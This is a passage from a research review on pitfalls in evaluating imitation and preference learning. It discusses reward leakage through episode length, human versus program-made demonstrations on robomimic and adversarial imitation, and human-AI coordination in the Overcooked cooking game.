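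These repairs take little work, and they resolve the objection about early endings without a move to Minecraft. They don't increase the number of sensible goals, but a researcher can get around that by choosing a goal that the environment doesn't suggest. Christiano and colleagues did this when they taught their Hopper to do backflips. A researcher could also teach a Pong agent to lose on purpose. An agent that had only learned to keep the ball in play would then score badly, so a good score would be much better evidence that the agent had learned from people.

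### What curiosity finds in Atari

Fixing the length of episodes may still leave a game's own design to guide the agent. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 48 Atari games without showing them the score as a reward. The agents earned a reward for surprise instead. One network condensed each image into a list of features, another predicted the next list from the current image and the agent's action, and the agent's reward was the squared error of the prediction:

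reward = ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The agents therefore sought out situations that they couldn't yet predict. One version, which learned its features by working out which action had led from one image to the next, scored more game points than a random agent in 75% of the games. A version with features from an untrained, random network did so in 70%. For most of the training period, the figures were 71% and 67%.

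In Breakout, curiosity can lead an agent to score points. The player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick that disappears makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict. Losing all the lives brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. A curious agent therefore keeps the ball in play and breaks bricks, which also earns points.

Shah and colleagues cite this study as evidence that agents driven only by curiosity tend to get high scores in Atari. That is a little stronger than the main figures support, because an agent can beat a random one without scoring high. Burda and colleagues report scores comparable to those of agents trained on the game's reward, but only "in some cases". In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones. In Pong, the agent kept the ball bouncing for longer and longer, but its score stopped improving.

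Shah and colleagues also connect the result to games that end when the agent dies, but Burda and colleagues had removed the end-of-episode signal because it reveals too much. They note that one point for every step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout and some other games. In their experiments, death returned the agent to the beginning of the game, where it earned little because it could predict everything. Game designers, they suggest, arrange their games so that a player who looks for something new also makes progress.

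This makes the study a bigger problem for anyone who wants to repair Atari than Shah and colleagues imply. Making episodes a constant length removes a signal that Burda and colleagues had already removed, and their agents still beat random play in most games. But an agent that learns from comparisons gets no reward for surprise unless a researcher adds one. The study shows that an agent can earn points in these games without human guidance, but not that ordinary preference learners do so.

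A researcher can check whether an environment gives away the goal by training the same agent without the human information and reporting its score as a baseline. For example, suppose a new method scores 2,000 on Hopper, the expert scores 3,000, and an agent trained on a constant reward scores 1,000. The method reaches 67% of the expert's score but closes only half of the gap between the constant-reward agent and the expert.

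Researchers can also leak the hidden reward to an agent by tuning a method's settings on it, even when episodes have a fixed length. Shah points out that they may then overestimate how well the method learns from people, because nobody could do that tuning on a task without a programmed reward.

### Variable-length tasks in 2025 and 2026

Variable-length episodes remain in use. The current Hopper still ends an episode by default when the agent falls, and published recordings also contain episodes of varying length. Kallinteris's *simple v0* contains 999,206 steps of a slow-hopping policy in 1,952 episodes, an average of about 512 steps per episode, or roughly half the limit.

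Some recent work openly uses early endings as a training signal. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) trains agents to reach given goals in navigation and locomotion tasks, where the end of an episode is a one-bit signal of failure. It found that an existing method overestimated the agent's prospects because it didn't account for failure cutting off possible futures. Correcting this improved survival and success in reaching goals. The signal isn't a leak, because the researchers want the agent to learn from it and do not claim that the agent inferred the danger from people.

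Other researchers have had to correct the bias in methods that learn from demonstrations. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) applies AIRL to recorded driving, with episodes that end when a car crashes or leaves the road. The discriminator usually identifies the simulated cars correctly, so their average reward is negative, and the incentive to avoid a crash weakens as the discriminator improves. The paper adds an adjustable amount to every reward to return the average to a chosen target. This is sensible for building a driving simulator, but in a comparison of imitation methods, the chosen target would be a hint about how much survival matters.

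Robot manipulation has the opposite problem, because success often ends the episode. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) explains that positive rewards can lead such an agent to delay finishing the task to keep collecting them. It describes a correction from 2023 that caps the learned reward and subtracts the maximum, so that every step carries a penalty and the agent benefits from finishing.

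The closest recent parallel to the constant-reward hopper comes from agents that learn from human interventions. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can stop an agent that is about to go wrong, and the agent should learn from these stops while staying close to an existing policy. When the researchers set the reward for interventions to zero but still let each stop end the episode, the agent learned to avoid being stopped, and this made its success rate on the task collapse.

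To fix this, they treated a stop as an interruption. The episode still ends, but the agent estimates future reward from the next state as if the task had continued, so a stop no longer removes from that estimate all the reward the agent could have earned afterwards.

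## Do rankings hold when the demonstrations come from people instead of programs?

Demonstrations can mislead a test of imitation even when the environment reveals nothing about the goal. Researchers often record them from a program already trained with reinforcement learning, because it can produce thousands of runs with little effort. The agent then learns to copy a program, although its designers want it to copy people. Two large studies published in 2021 used both kinds of demonstration, and in each, the better method depended on whether the demonstrations came from programs or people.

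### Six algorithms on a robot arm

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested six algorithms on eight robot-arm tasks, five in simulation and three on a real arm. They released the tasks and recordings under the name robomimic. In the simplest task, Lift, the arm picks up a small cube. In Can, it moves a drinks can from one bin to another. In Square, it fits a square nut over a rod. In Transport, one arm passes a hammer to another, and in Tool Hang, an arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it.

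People recorded demonstrations by steering the simulated arm with a smartphone while watching a video. On most tasks, one experienced operator recorded a set of 200 demonstrations, and six operators of differing skill recorded 50 each for a second set. For the machine-generated set, the researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent, saved copies of it at regular intervals, and recorded 300 attempts by each copy. They did this only for Lift and Can, because reinforcement learning could not solve the other tasks even after a lot of tuning. A benchmark that uses only demonstrations from trained agents therefore leaves out tasks those agents cannot yet do.

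The clearest change of ranking involves two algorithms called BC-RNN and BCQ. BC-RNN is behavioural cloning with a memory. Plain cloning (BC) depends only on the current observation, whereas BC-RNN uses a recurrent neural network, which passes a list of numbers h from each step to the next:

(action, next h) = network(observation, h)

The network trains on short sequences of recorded steps, so it can learn to store useful facts about the recent past in h, such as how long the arm has been still.

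BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) is a form of *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from fixed recordings and their rewards without trying anything out. In robomimic the reward is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. BCQ trains a network, Q, to estimate the future reward that follows an action, and each recorded step supplies a target for that estimate:

target = reward + γ × (highest Q among the proposed actions in the next situation)

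Q tends to be too high for actions that never occur in the recordings. BCQ therefore trains another network to propose actions like the recorded ones, and considers only those. When the agent acts, it picks the proposal with the highest Q. In principle, this lets BCQ learn from poor recordings. If half the recorded grasps drop the can, cloning copies both kinds of grasp, but BCQ should choose the kind that led to success.

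| Source of the Can demonstrations | BC | BC-RNN | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agents | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% |
| One experienced person | 95.3% | 100% | 88.7% |
| Six people | 86.0% | 100% | 62.7% |

BCQ had the highest success rate of all six algorithms on the machine-generated data and the second lowest on both human sets.

BC-RNN's lead of 37 points on the six people's data is far larger than the variation between runs, but BCQ's lead on the machine data is less certain. Each figure averages three training runs, and each run's score is the best of 40 evaluations of 50 episodes each. With 50 episodes, every score is a multiple of 2%, so only one set of run scores fits the published averages and spreads, with 74, 76 and 76 for BCQ and 66, 68 and 72 for BC-RNN. Every BCQ run beat every BC-RNN run. The 95% interval for BCQ's lead is about 1 to 12 points if the two algorithms vary equally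 between runs, but its lower end falls to about zero without that assumption. The reversal between BCQ and plain cloning is more certain. BCQ led by 10.7 points on the machine data and trailed by 23.3 on the six people's data, and both intervals exclude zero.

Lift gives some evidence on whether rankings hold. BCQ beat BC-RNN by 91.3% to 70.7% on machine-generated data, but both reached 100% on human data, so we can't tell from this task whether their order would have changed. Mandlekar and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning generally copes badly with human data. CQL, another offline algorithm, did perform badly on human data, but it also reached only 1.3% on the machine-generated Can data, so its failure had little to do with the data coming from people.

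### Was it the people or the failures?

The machine data also differ from the human data in size and success rate. The machine-generated Can set has 3,900 attempts, 13 times as many as the six people recorded. Most of the saved agents that produced it never succeeded, and only the last few reached success rates of 70–80%, whereas the human sets contain only successes. BCQ's advantage might therefore come from the failures or the larger quantity of data, in which case BCQ would also do better on a large human set with many failures.

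In an experiment by Mandlekar and colleagues, an experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one in which the can reached the bin and one in which the arm tossed it away. BC-RNN succeeded 70.0% of the time after training on this set, although it can come close to 100% with 100 good demonstrations alone. BCQ should have been able to tell the two kinds apart from their rewards, but it succeeded only 44.7% of the time. Including failures was therefore not enough to restore BCQ's lead. The amount of data remains a possible cause, which a researcher could test by training both algorithms on only 300 of the machine's attempts.

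### Harder tasks, different inputs

In the same experiments, the differences between algorithms depended on how hard the task was. Five of the six algorithms scored 100% on human demonstrations of Lift, so Lift could not separate those five. On Transport, plain cloning succeeded 17.3% of the time and BC-RNN 71.3%. Skilled operators' demonstrations last about 469 steps for Transport and 48 for Lift, and Mandlekar and colleagues observe that memory helps more on longer tasks.

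Tool Hang does not fit that pattern, though its demonstrations are just as long. In the results so far, the agents received the exact positions of the objects. The researchers also trained agents on camera images:

| Task and input | BC | BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|
| Transport, exact positions | 17.3% | 71.3% |
| Transport, camera images | 55.3% | 72.0% |
| Tool Hang, exact positions | 29.3% | 19.3% |
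| Tool Hang, camera images | 20.0% | 67.3% |

With exact positions, plain cloning had a higher average than BC-RNN on Tool Hang, the hardest task in the collection. That 10-point lead could be luck, since each algorithm was run only three times, but BC-RNN's 47-point lead with images could not be. Both rows use the same human demonstrations, so the demonstrators don't explain the difference. The input may not fully explain it either, because the image agents also had larger networks and trained for longer. Anyone reporting how many points memory adds on Tool Hang needs to state what the robot could observe.

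The researchers trained only BC-RNN on the real arm, so their ranking of algorithms comes only from simulation. BC-RNN succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts at Lift, 22 of 30 at Can and 1 of 30 at Tool Hang. The researchers also confirmed that randomly shifting the training images matters outside simulation. Without it, success on Can fell from 73.3% to 26.7%.

### Two reward formulas

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks using adversarial imitation, in which a discriminator supplies the agent's reward. Five tasks used simulated bodies such as Hopper and the humanoid, and five used a simulated five-fingered hand. Opening a door and hammering a nail each appear twice among the hand tasks, once with demonstrations from a trained agent and once with demonstrations from a person.

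This design avoids the problem of unequal quantities, because every task came with 11 demonstrations. It also reduces the influence of tuning. In the main experiment, the program drew more than 40 settings at random for each agent, and the researchers judged each option by the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents that used it. That is roughly the best score to expect from 13 random configurations, since the chance that all 13 fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. An option cannot rank first on this measure because of one lucky combination of settings, although all the agents shared one code base.

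The AIRL reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), did best on every task with demonstrations made by programs, once the researchers had corrected for the bias towards longer or shorter episodes, but the GAIL reward, −ln(1 − D), did best with demonstrations made by people. That bias cannot explain the result with human demonstrations, because the door and hammer episodes always last 200 steps.

The GAIL and AIRL reward formulas nearly agree about steps that look like the demonstrator's. At D = 0.999, both give about 6.9. At D = 0.001, when the discriminator classifies a step as almost certainly the agent's, GAIL gives nearly zero and AIRL gives −6.9. AIRL therefore penalizes the agent much more for doing something the demonstrator never did.

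Orsini and colleagues relate this to two measures of the difference between probability distributions. Let p be the share of time that the agent spends in a situation, q the demonstrator's share, and m the average of the two. If the discriminator is perfect, the AIRL reward leads the agent to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the GAIL reward leads it to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

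KL(p, q) = sum of p ln(p / q)

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

If the agent spends 1% of its time in a situation that the demonstrator never enters, q is zero there and the KL divergence is infinite. The same situation adds only about 0.003 to the JS divergence, which cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

An agent that learns from people may not be able to avoid such mismatches. Each recording stopped when the person decided that the door was open or the nail was in. Some recordings ran past 200 steps, but the agent always has to act for exactly 200. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a bounded penalty works better when an exact match is impossible, though they did not test this separately.

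The other reversal is that giving the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as the situations improved results on most tasks with program-made demonstrations but worsened them with human demonstrations. The likely reason is again the length of the recordings, since an agent that makes the same movement at a different speed has to take different actions. If so, part of the difference between people and programs comes from how these demonstrations were recorded, and that part might disappear if people had the same 200-step limit.

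Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that two environments are too few for general conclusions. They also graded the agents with the environment's coded reward, which did not quite match the person's goal. The door task gives the highest reward for a fully open door, and the person may have stopped slightly short of that. Some of the hammer recordings received so little reward that the researchers suspect the demonstrator failed.

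### Pauses and memory

A person steering a robot sometimes stops to think. Suppose an operator holds the arm still for 19 steps before closing the gripper, and nothing the robot observes changes during the pause. In the recording, 95% of the actions in that situation are "stay still". A policy without memory will never close the gripper if it always picks the most common action. If it samples actions in proportion to the recording, it will take 20 steps on average to close the gripper, but about one time in 20 it will take more than 60. A policy with memory can learn to close the gripper after 19 steps.

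People follow plans that they began earlier, so the current observation does not determine what they do next. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested how much this matters with scripts designed to move a robot arm as people do. The scripts follow smooth random paths, grasp objects in varied ways, and occasionally make a mistake and recover. An agent that chose one action at a time almost always failed to learn from these demonstrations. An agent that chose 25 actions at once and carried them out before looking again, a technique called *action chunking*, performed far better. When Park and Levine made the script draw up a new plan at every step, so that its past no longer affected its actions, the gap between the two agents shrank but did not close.

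On older program-made data, including robomimic's machine-generated set, action chunking made much less difference. A researcher who used only those data could have dismissed the technique as unimportant. However, the benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their demonstrations, and most results average only two training runs. The experiment with constant re-planning is better evidence because it changes only the demonstrations. It also suggests that program-made demonstrations can be a fair substitute if somebody designs the program to reproduce the relevant human habits.

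BC-RNN's success on robomimic does not guarantee that other kinds of memory help. When Park and Levine let an agent see the previous 24 observations as well as the current one, it predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately but did worse at the task. This may be because it learned to repeat its last action, which is usually a good guess at the next action in a recording.

### Several strategies

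People also solve the same task in different ways. If some operators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that averages their actions will hit it. BC-RNN avoids this by assigning probabilities to several alternative actions. When Mandlekar and colleagues removed this feature, BC-RNN's success rate on the multi-person Transport data fell by 58% of its former value.

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) doubt that having several strategies in the demonstrations matters so much on the usual benchmarks. They compared policies that predict a single action with *generative* policies, which can produce different actions in the same situation. The two kinds tied on most of 28 benchmarks when they used the same network architectures. The generative policies led mainly on tasks that need precision, such as Tool Hang and Transport. On Tool Hang,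 replacing the generated action with the average of 64 generated actions lowered success only from 80% to 76%. Averaging would have lowered success far more if the generated actions had been split between distinct strategies, such as going left and going right.

Pan and colleagues then replaced the human demonstrations with recordings of a trained policy that always takes the same action in the same situation:

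| Demonstrations | Generative policy | Single-action policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78% | 58% |
| Trained policy | 72% | 64% |

The ranking held, but the lead fell from 20 points with human demonstrations to 8 with program-made ones, so the program-made demonstrations understated the difference here. The switch from people to a program was mild in this case, because the new recordings came from a generative policy that may have kept much of the manner of the people it had learned from.

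### Uneven skill

Of Robomimic's six operators, two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. On the Square task, plain cloning succeeded 58.7% of the time with the two best operators' demonstrations and 22.0% with the two worst operators'. BC-RNN succeeded 66.0% and 39.3% of the time, respectively. Adding the worst operators' 100 demonstrations to the best operators' 100 hurt plain cloning, which fell to 46.7%, but helped BC-RNN, which rose to 73.3%.

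Agents trained on poor demonstrations score lower partly because of the time limit. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained BC-RNN on the same recordings and scored it under several limits. Robomimic stops an episode after 25 seconds, and 13 of the inexperienced operators' 100 Square demonstrations last longer than that. An agent that copies their pace can run out of time while doing the task correctly.

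| 100 Square demonstrations from | Success within 25 s | Success within 100 s |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced operators | 55% | 57% |
| Inexperienced operators | 35% | 52% |

The longer time limit cut the gap from 20 points to 5, but most of the difference between the groups remained on Can. Guo and colleagues also found that mixing operators lowered the success rate. With 100 demonstrations, half from each group, the agents succeeded 47% of the time within 100 seconds, less often than with 100 from either group alone.

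### Newer methods and the same tasks

More recent work weakens the 2021 conclusion about offline reinforcement learning. *SERNF* (2026) compares a newer offline method with imitation on robomimic's multi-person data, using camera images. The newer method succeeded more often than imitation on Lift (91% versus 79%) and Square (68% versus 61%), and both reached 96% on Can. The gain on Lift is clear, but the gain on Square is small compared with the variation between its four runs. Offline reinforcement learning can evidently work with human demonstrations. Without a matching test on machine-generated data, though, it is unclear whether the newer method would still rank differently there.

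The Can task has become too easy for many comparisons, and *SERNF* describes it as saturated by imitation. Harder tasks are not yet saturated. The agents that Guo and colleagues trained on 100 demonstrations still failed about 40% of Square episodes, even with the longer limit, and the policies that Pan and colleagues compared still performed differently on Tool Hang and Transport. The original reversal between BCQ and BC-RNN comes from Can, so repeating the comparison with current methods would require a harder task with both kinds of demonstration.

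Program-made demonstrations also vary in how well policies learn from them. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that MimicGen produced more than 50,000 demonstrations by adapting about 200 human ones to new scenes. Policies trained on these did about as well as policies trained on additional human demonstrations. In *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), a policy trained on demonstrations that a language model helped generate reached 56.7%, against 97.7% with human demonstrations, even though the researchers kept only successful episodes and matched the number of episodes and the training budget. In *DiscoDemo* (2026), demonstrations from some existing reinforcement learning methods led to short, efficient episodes but limited success. Human demonstrations are therefore not always harder to learn from. These experiments show that scores depend on the source of the data, but they compare datasets and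 provide little evidence about which learning algorithm would perform best.

Only some recent studies have checked their results on human demonstrations. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) took a result from synthetic benchmarks and rechecked it on robomimic's multi-person data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *SD2AIL*, compared adversarial imitation methods only on Hopper and three other simulated bodies. Orsini and colleagues had found that extra safeguards against an overfitted discriminator made little or no difference on these four tasks but mattered more with human demonstrations. On Hopper, SD2AIL's new method scored 3,441, which was 89 points, or less than 3%, above the previous best.

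Researchers can test methods on human demonstrations without a robot or a long task. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) used human demonstrations of Lunar Lander, a small spacecraft-landing game. The established imitation methods appeared unable to learn from these demonstrations, while the paper's own method did clearly better over three runs.

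## What did the cooking game Overcooked show about coordination with people?

An agent that imitates a demonstrator may work alone after training, but one that works beside a person depends on what that person does next. By 2019, researchers had produced very strong players of Go, StarCraft and Dota through *self-play*, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a small cooking game to test whether self-play also produces good teammates.

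Overcooked became a popular benchmark for *zero-shot coordination*, or working with a partner never met in training, without practicing together first. Zhang, Liang and colleagues report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) that over 700 papers on the subject use the game.

### Two cooks and five kitchens

The game is a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move around a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with the square it faces. A standard game lasts 400 steps, and both cooks see the whole kitchen.

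| Layout | Kitchen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room with one pot | The cooks get in each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two areas, one closer to the onions and one closer to the serving counter | Each cook should do the jobs that are quicker from that side |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow corridor in a ring | The cooks collide unless they go round in compatible directions |
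| Forced Coordination | Onions and dishes on one side, pots and serving counter on the other | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A larger loop around a counter | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round, but this isn't obvious |

Both cooks share a coded reward, so the agent only has to cope with how its partner plays, not learn what its partner wants.

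### Mistakes in competitive and shared games

Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to explain why an agent can beat people at a game without being able to work with them. In each tree, the agent moves and a person replies. In the competitive tree, the person loses whatever the agent gains. The agent goes right because it expects the person's best reply to leave it with 3 points, and it gets 7 if the person blunders.

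In the shared tree, both players receive the same reward. The agent goes left because the person's best reply would give them 8 points each. If the person picks the other reply, they each get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

If R(a, h) is the agent's reward after its move a and the person's reply h, the agent is solving one of these problems:

competitive game: choose a to maximise the minimum of R(a, h) over h

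shared game: choose a to maximise the maximum of R(a, h) over h

The minimum is a guarantee because any other reply gives the agent at least as much, whereas in the shared game any other reply gives it at most as much. If the person errs with probability p, going left is worth 8 − 7p on average. If another move would earn 5 points whatever the person did, the agent should prefer that move once p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. An agent that has only played with expert copies of itself has had no chance to learn this.

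A team can fail even when the partner makes no mistake. In the card game Hanabi, agents trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. A sensible person who had never played with these agents would not know that.

### Training with a model of people

To give an agent some experience of human play, Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They discarded games that were cut short or scored below roughly what one person could score alone, which left 12 to 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 steps long. They randomly split these games in half and trained a behavioural cloning model on each half. One model served as the agent's practice partner, and the other, called the *human proxy*, stood in for a person in the test.

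They compared four kinds of agent:

- The self-play agent trained with copies of itself.
- The population agent trained in a group of three, in which a modified copy of the best member regularly replaced the worst.
- The human-aware agent trained with the cloned practice partner. On most layouts it began in self-play, because otherwise it tended to let the cloned partner do all the work.
- The imitation agent was the practice partner itself, used as a teammate.

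The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the proxy, where they struggled to match the imitation agent. The human-aware agent did much better with the proxy than either of them. The scores are averages over five training runs with 100 games each. The proxy's poor play cannot fully explain the drop in scores, since an agent trained with the proxy scored far higher with it.

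The study also tested planning on two layouts. A program computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks, carried out one step, and planned again after each move by its partner. It outscored the self-play agents when paired with itself, but its score fell drastically with the proxy, apparently in large part because its plans assumed a partner who moves without delay, and people are slower. The planner did well again when it was given the proxy's exact policy. When it used the practice partner as its model of the proxy, the two cooks often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

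The experiment omits the human-aware agent's score with a copy of itself, so it doesn't quite show that the ranking reverses between the two kinds of test. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a more complete comparison in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. They trained each of several methods ten times, then tested every agent with a copy of itself and in *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. One method, fictitious co-play, trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them.

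| Layout | Self-play agents, with a copy | Fictitious co-play, with a copy | Self-play agents, in cross-play | Fictitious co-play, in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 224 | 187 | 227 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 159 | 41 | 166 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 128 | 10 | 140 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 103 | 32 | 107 |

On all four layouts, the ranking of the two methods reverses between play with copies and cross-play. On Cramped Room the lead with copies could be luck, but on the other three layouts the differences in both settings are several times larger than their standard errors. Neither method is Kang and colleagues' own, and the kitchen and the scoring stay the same in both settings. The comparison is still not perfectly controlled, because cross-play pairs each agent with separately trained agents from the same method, and agents trained by fictitious co-play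 are probably easier to work with.

### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and paired each with the self-play, the population or the human-aware agent for all five layouts. The human-aware agent had the highest average score on three layouts and roughly tied with the better of the other agents on the remaining two. On some layouts, people scored significantly more with it than pairs of people had scored together.

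The paper charts these averages but doesn't list them. Its analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, gave F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01. This implies that the choice of agent accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores that the other factors left unexplained. The human-aware agent scored higher than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). The analysis treated each game as a separate observation, although each person played up to five, so it may overstate the certainty of these results.

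The result also depends on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, some because the person did nothing and others because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see how it would fail. With such games included, F fell to 4.10, and the lead over the self-play agent was not quite significant (p = .06). (The paper gives p < .01 for the overall test here too, but F(2, 250) = 4.10 corresponds to about .018.) Removing them is reasonable if the question is how well an agent cooks with a willing partner, but people with a new household robot may well begin by getting in its way too.

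Carroll and colleagues suggest that the pattern was weaker with people than with the proxy because people adapt. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying a soup always tried to go right and then down, even when somebody stood in the corner and blocked that route. People learned to keep out of the corner, which the proxy could not do. On Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one particular direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Another possible reason is that the two tests did not use quite the same agents. After the user study, the researchers improved the agents' training settings but updated only the simulated results.

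Tests with the proxy therefore exaggerated the human-aware agent's advantage, but they broadly matched tests with people on which agent was best. One match can't show how well proxies reproduce human rankings in general.

### Testing rare situations one at a time

An average score can hide rare failures. If a situation arises once in 1,000 games, there is a 74% chance that it won't arise in a study of 300 games, but it would arise about 100 times if 100,000 users each played once. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) first tried to measure robustness with human partners, but people differed so much that the study would have needed huge samples. They instead borrowed an idea from software engineering, the *unit test*, which checks that a program gives the right result in one specific case.

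Knott and colleagues tested agents in situations where the right action is obvious to a person. Some tests vary the state of the kitchen, such as leaving a finished soup on a counter for the agent to deliver. Others vary the partner, who may be stubbornly carrying a soup along a path that the agent is blocking. A third group requires memory, such as when the partner has stopped playing and the agent should notice and take over. They ran each test 50 times, with agents from five training runs on each of four new layouts. No trained agent passed more than 65% of the tests.

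They also calculated each agent's average reward with 20 simulated partners. Half of these were behavioural cloning models. The others were planners that imitated human habits, such as pausing to think after each job. The two measures could disagree sharply, as they did when Knott and colleagues tested the human models themselves:

| Human model | Average reward | Kitchen tests passed | Partner tests passed | Memory tests passed |
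|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 71.8 | 21% | 45% | 29% |
| Planner fitted to human play | 77.7 | 81% | 74% | 53% |

The two models looked nearly equal on reward alone. But the cloned model had learned from a limited set of recorded games and often failed in positions outside them, while the planner could work out what to do anywhere. The planner may also have had some advantage because the same researchers designed both it and the tests.

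The choice of measure changed a conclusion about training as well. Agents normally begin every training game in the same starting position. Knott and colleagues began some agents' games from moments in recorded human games, which they call diverse starts. This raised the pass rate for nearly every kind of test and partner, but average reward stayed the same for agents that trained with cloned partners and fell for those that trained with planners. Reward alone would therefore have made diverse starts look useless or harmful, even though the kitchens, agents and simulated partners were the same for both measures.

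Practice with a mixture of cloned and planning partners had the opposite effect. It raised the average reward well above that of agents trained with cloned partners alone, but left the test results about the same. The gain came entirely from one layout, Bottleneck, where the cooks share a corridor that only one can pass through at a time. The simulated partners used to measure reward were also an equal mixture of clones and planners, so these agents had already practised with the same kinds of partners.

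### Unfamiliar states or incompatible habits?

The success of diverse starts raises a doubt about the 2019 result. Self-play agents may fail with strangers, human or not, only because strangers lead them into positions they have never seen. Gessler and colleagues pursued this idea in 2025 with a guessing game and an experiment on the original five kitchens.

In their Button Game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which. Alice presses one of N buttons, and one of 2N light bulbs comes on. With the buttons numbered from 0, the number of the bulb is

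2 × (number of the button) + (0 for a cat, 1 for a dog)

If Alice sees a dog and presses button 3, bulb 7 lights up. Even bulbs always mean a cat and odd bulbs a dog, whichever button she presses, so Bob can guess correctly every time without any agreement with Alice. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents in self-play. Each pair played well together, but agents from different pairs failed when matched with each other. In one pair, an agent called Alice always pressed button 0, so her partner Bob saw only bulbs 0 and 1 in training and never learned how to respond to bulb 7. Another Bob, trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, got a perfect score with every partner. The apparent coordination failure came from a lack of *state coverage*, meaning that the agent had not seen enough of the situations it might face.

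To look for the same problem in Overcooked, they trained ten agents per layout in ordinary self-play and another ten with unfamiliar starting states. In the second group, every agent first played with every other, and the program saved every tenth state of these games. Each agent then trained with copies of itself, starting each game from a random saved state. This cycle ran ten times, and both groups had the same total training.

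| Layout | Ordinary: with a copy | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Added states: with a copy | Added states: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

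The published gaps come from unrounded scores. Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages had almost no gap to close. On the other three layouts, some pairs of ordinary agents had delivered almost no soups, and these failures disappeared. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies mainly in state coverage and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

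### Is Overcooked unsuitable?

The experiment shows that state coverage matters a great deal. On Coordination Ring, the added states raised cross-play scores by 102 points, or 86% of the original gap. The remaining gap of 71 points is larger than this suggests because the agents also got better at playing with their copies. Some discovered a faster strategy worth around 300 points, while others still scored about 200 to 220, so part of the remaining gap may come from pairing fast agents with slower ones.

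But 71 points is three or four soups per game, and a gap of 44 points remains on Counter Circuit. Some of the remaining gap could come from real disagreement about how to share the work. On Coordination Ring, two cooks who can each see everything will still collide if one prefers to move clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

The added states also came from games between the same agents that were later paired in the test. These agents never trained together, but they had some indirect experience of each other's play, because each had practised in positions that its future partners had helped to create. Drawing the saved states from one group of agents and the test partners from another would show how much this helped.

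Carroll and colleagues had considered the same explanation in 2019, that practice with a cloned human might help simply because a clone plays more erratically than a self-play agent and so leads its partner into more varied states. They thought this unlikely. Their best evidence was that the planner also did badly with the proxy, even though it can plan from any position and so no state is unfamiliar to it. On the two layouts where they tried it, its poor performance came from a wrong expectation about its partner. They conceded that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance.

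Zhang and colleagues offer further evidence that training on varied states is not always enough to prepare agents for new partners. In their foraging task, two agents on a grid earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained in self-play with many different goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, these agents scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with a varied population of partners.

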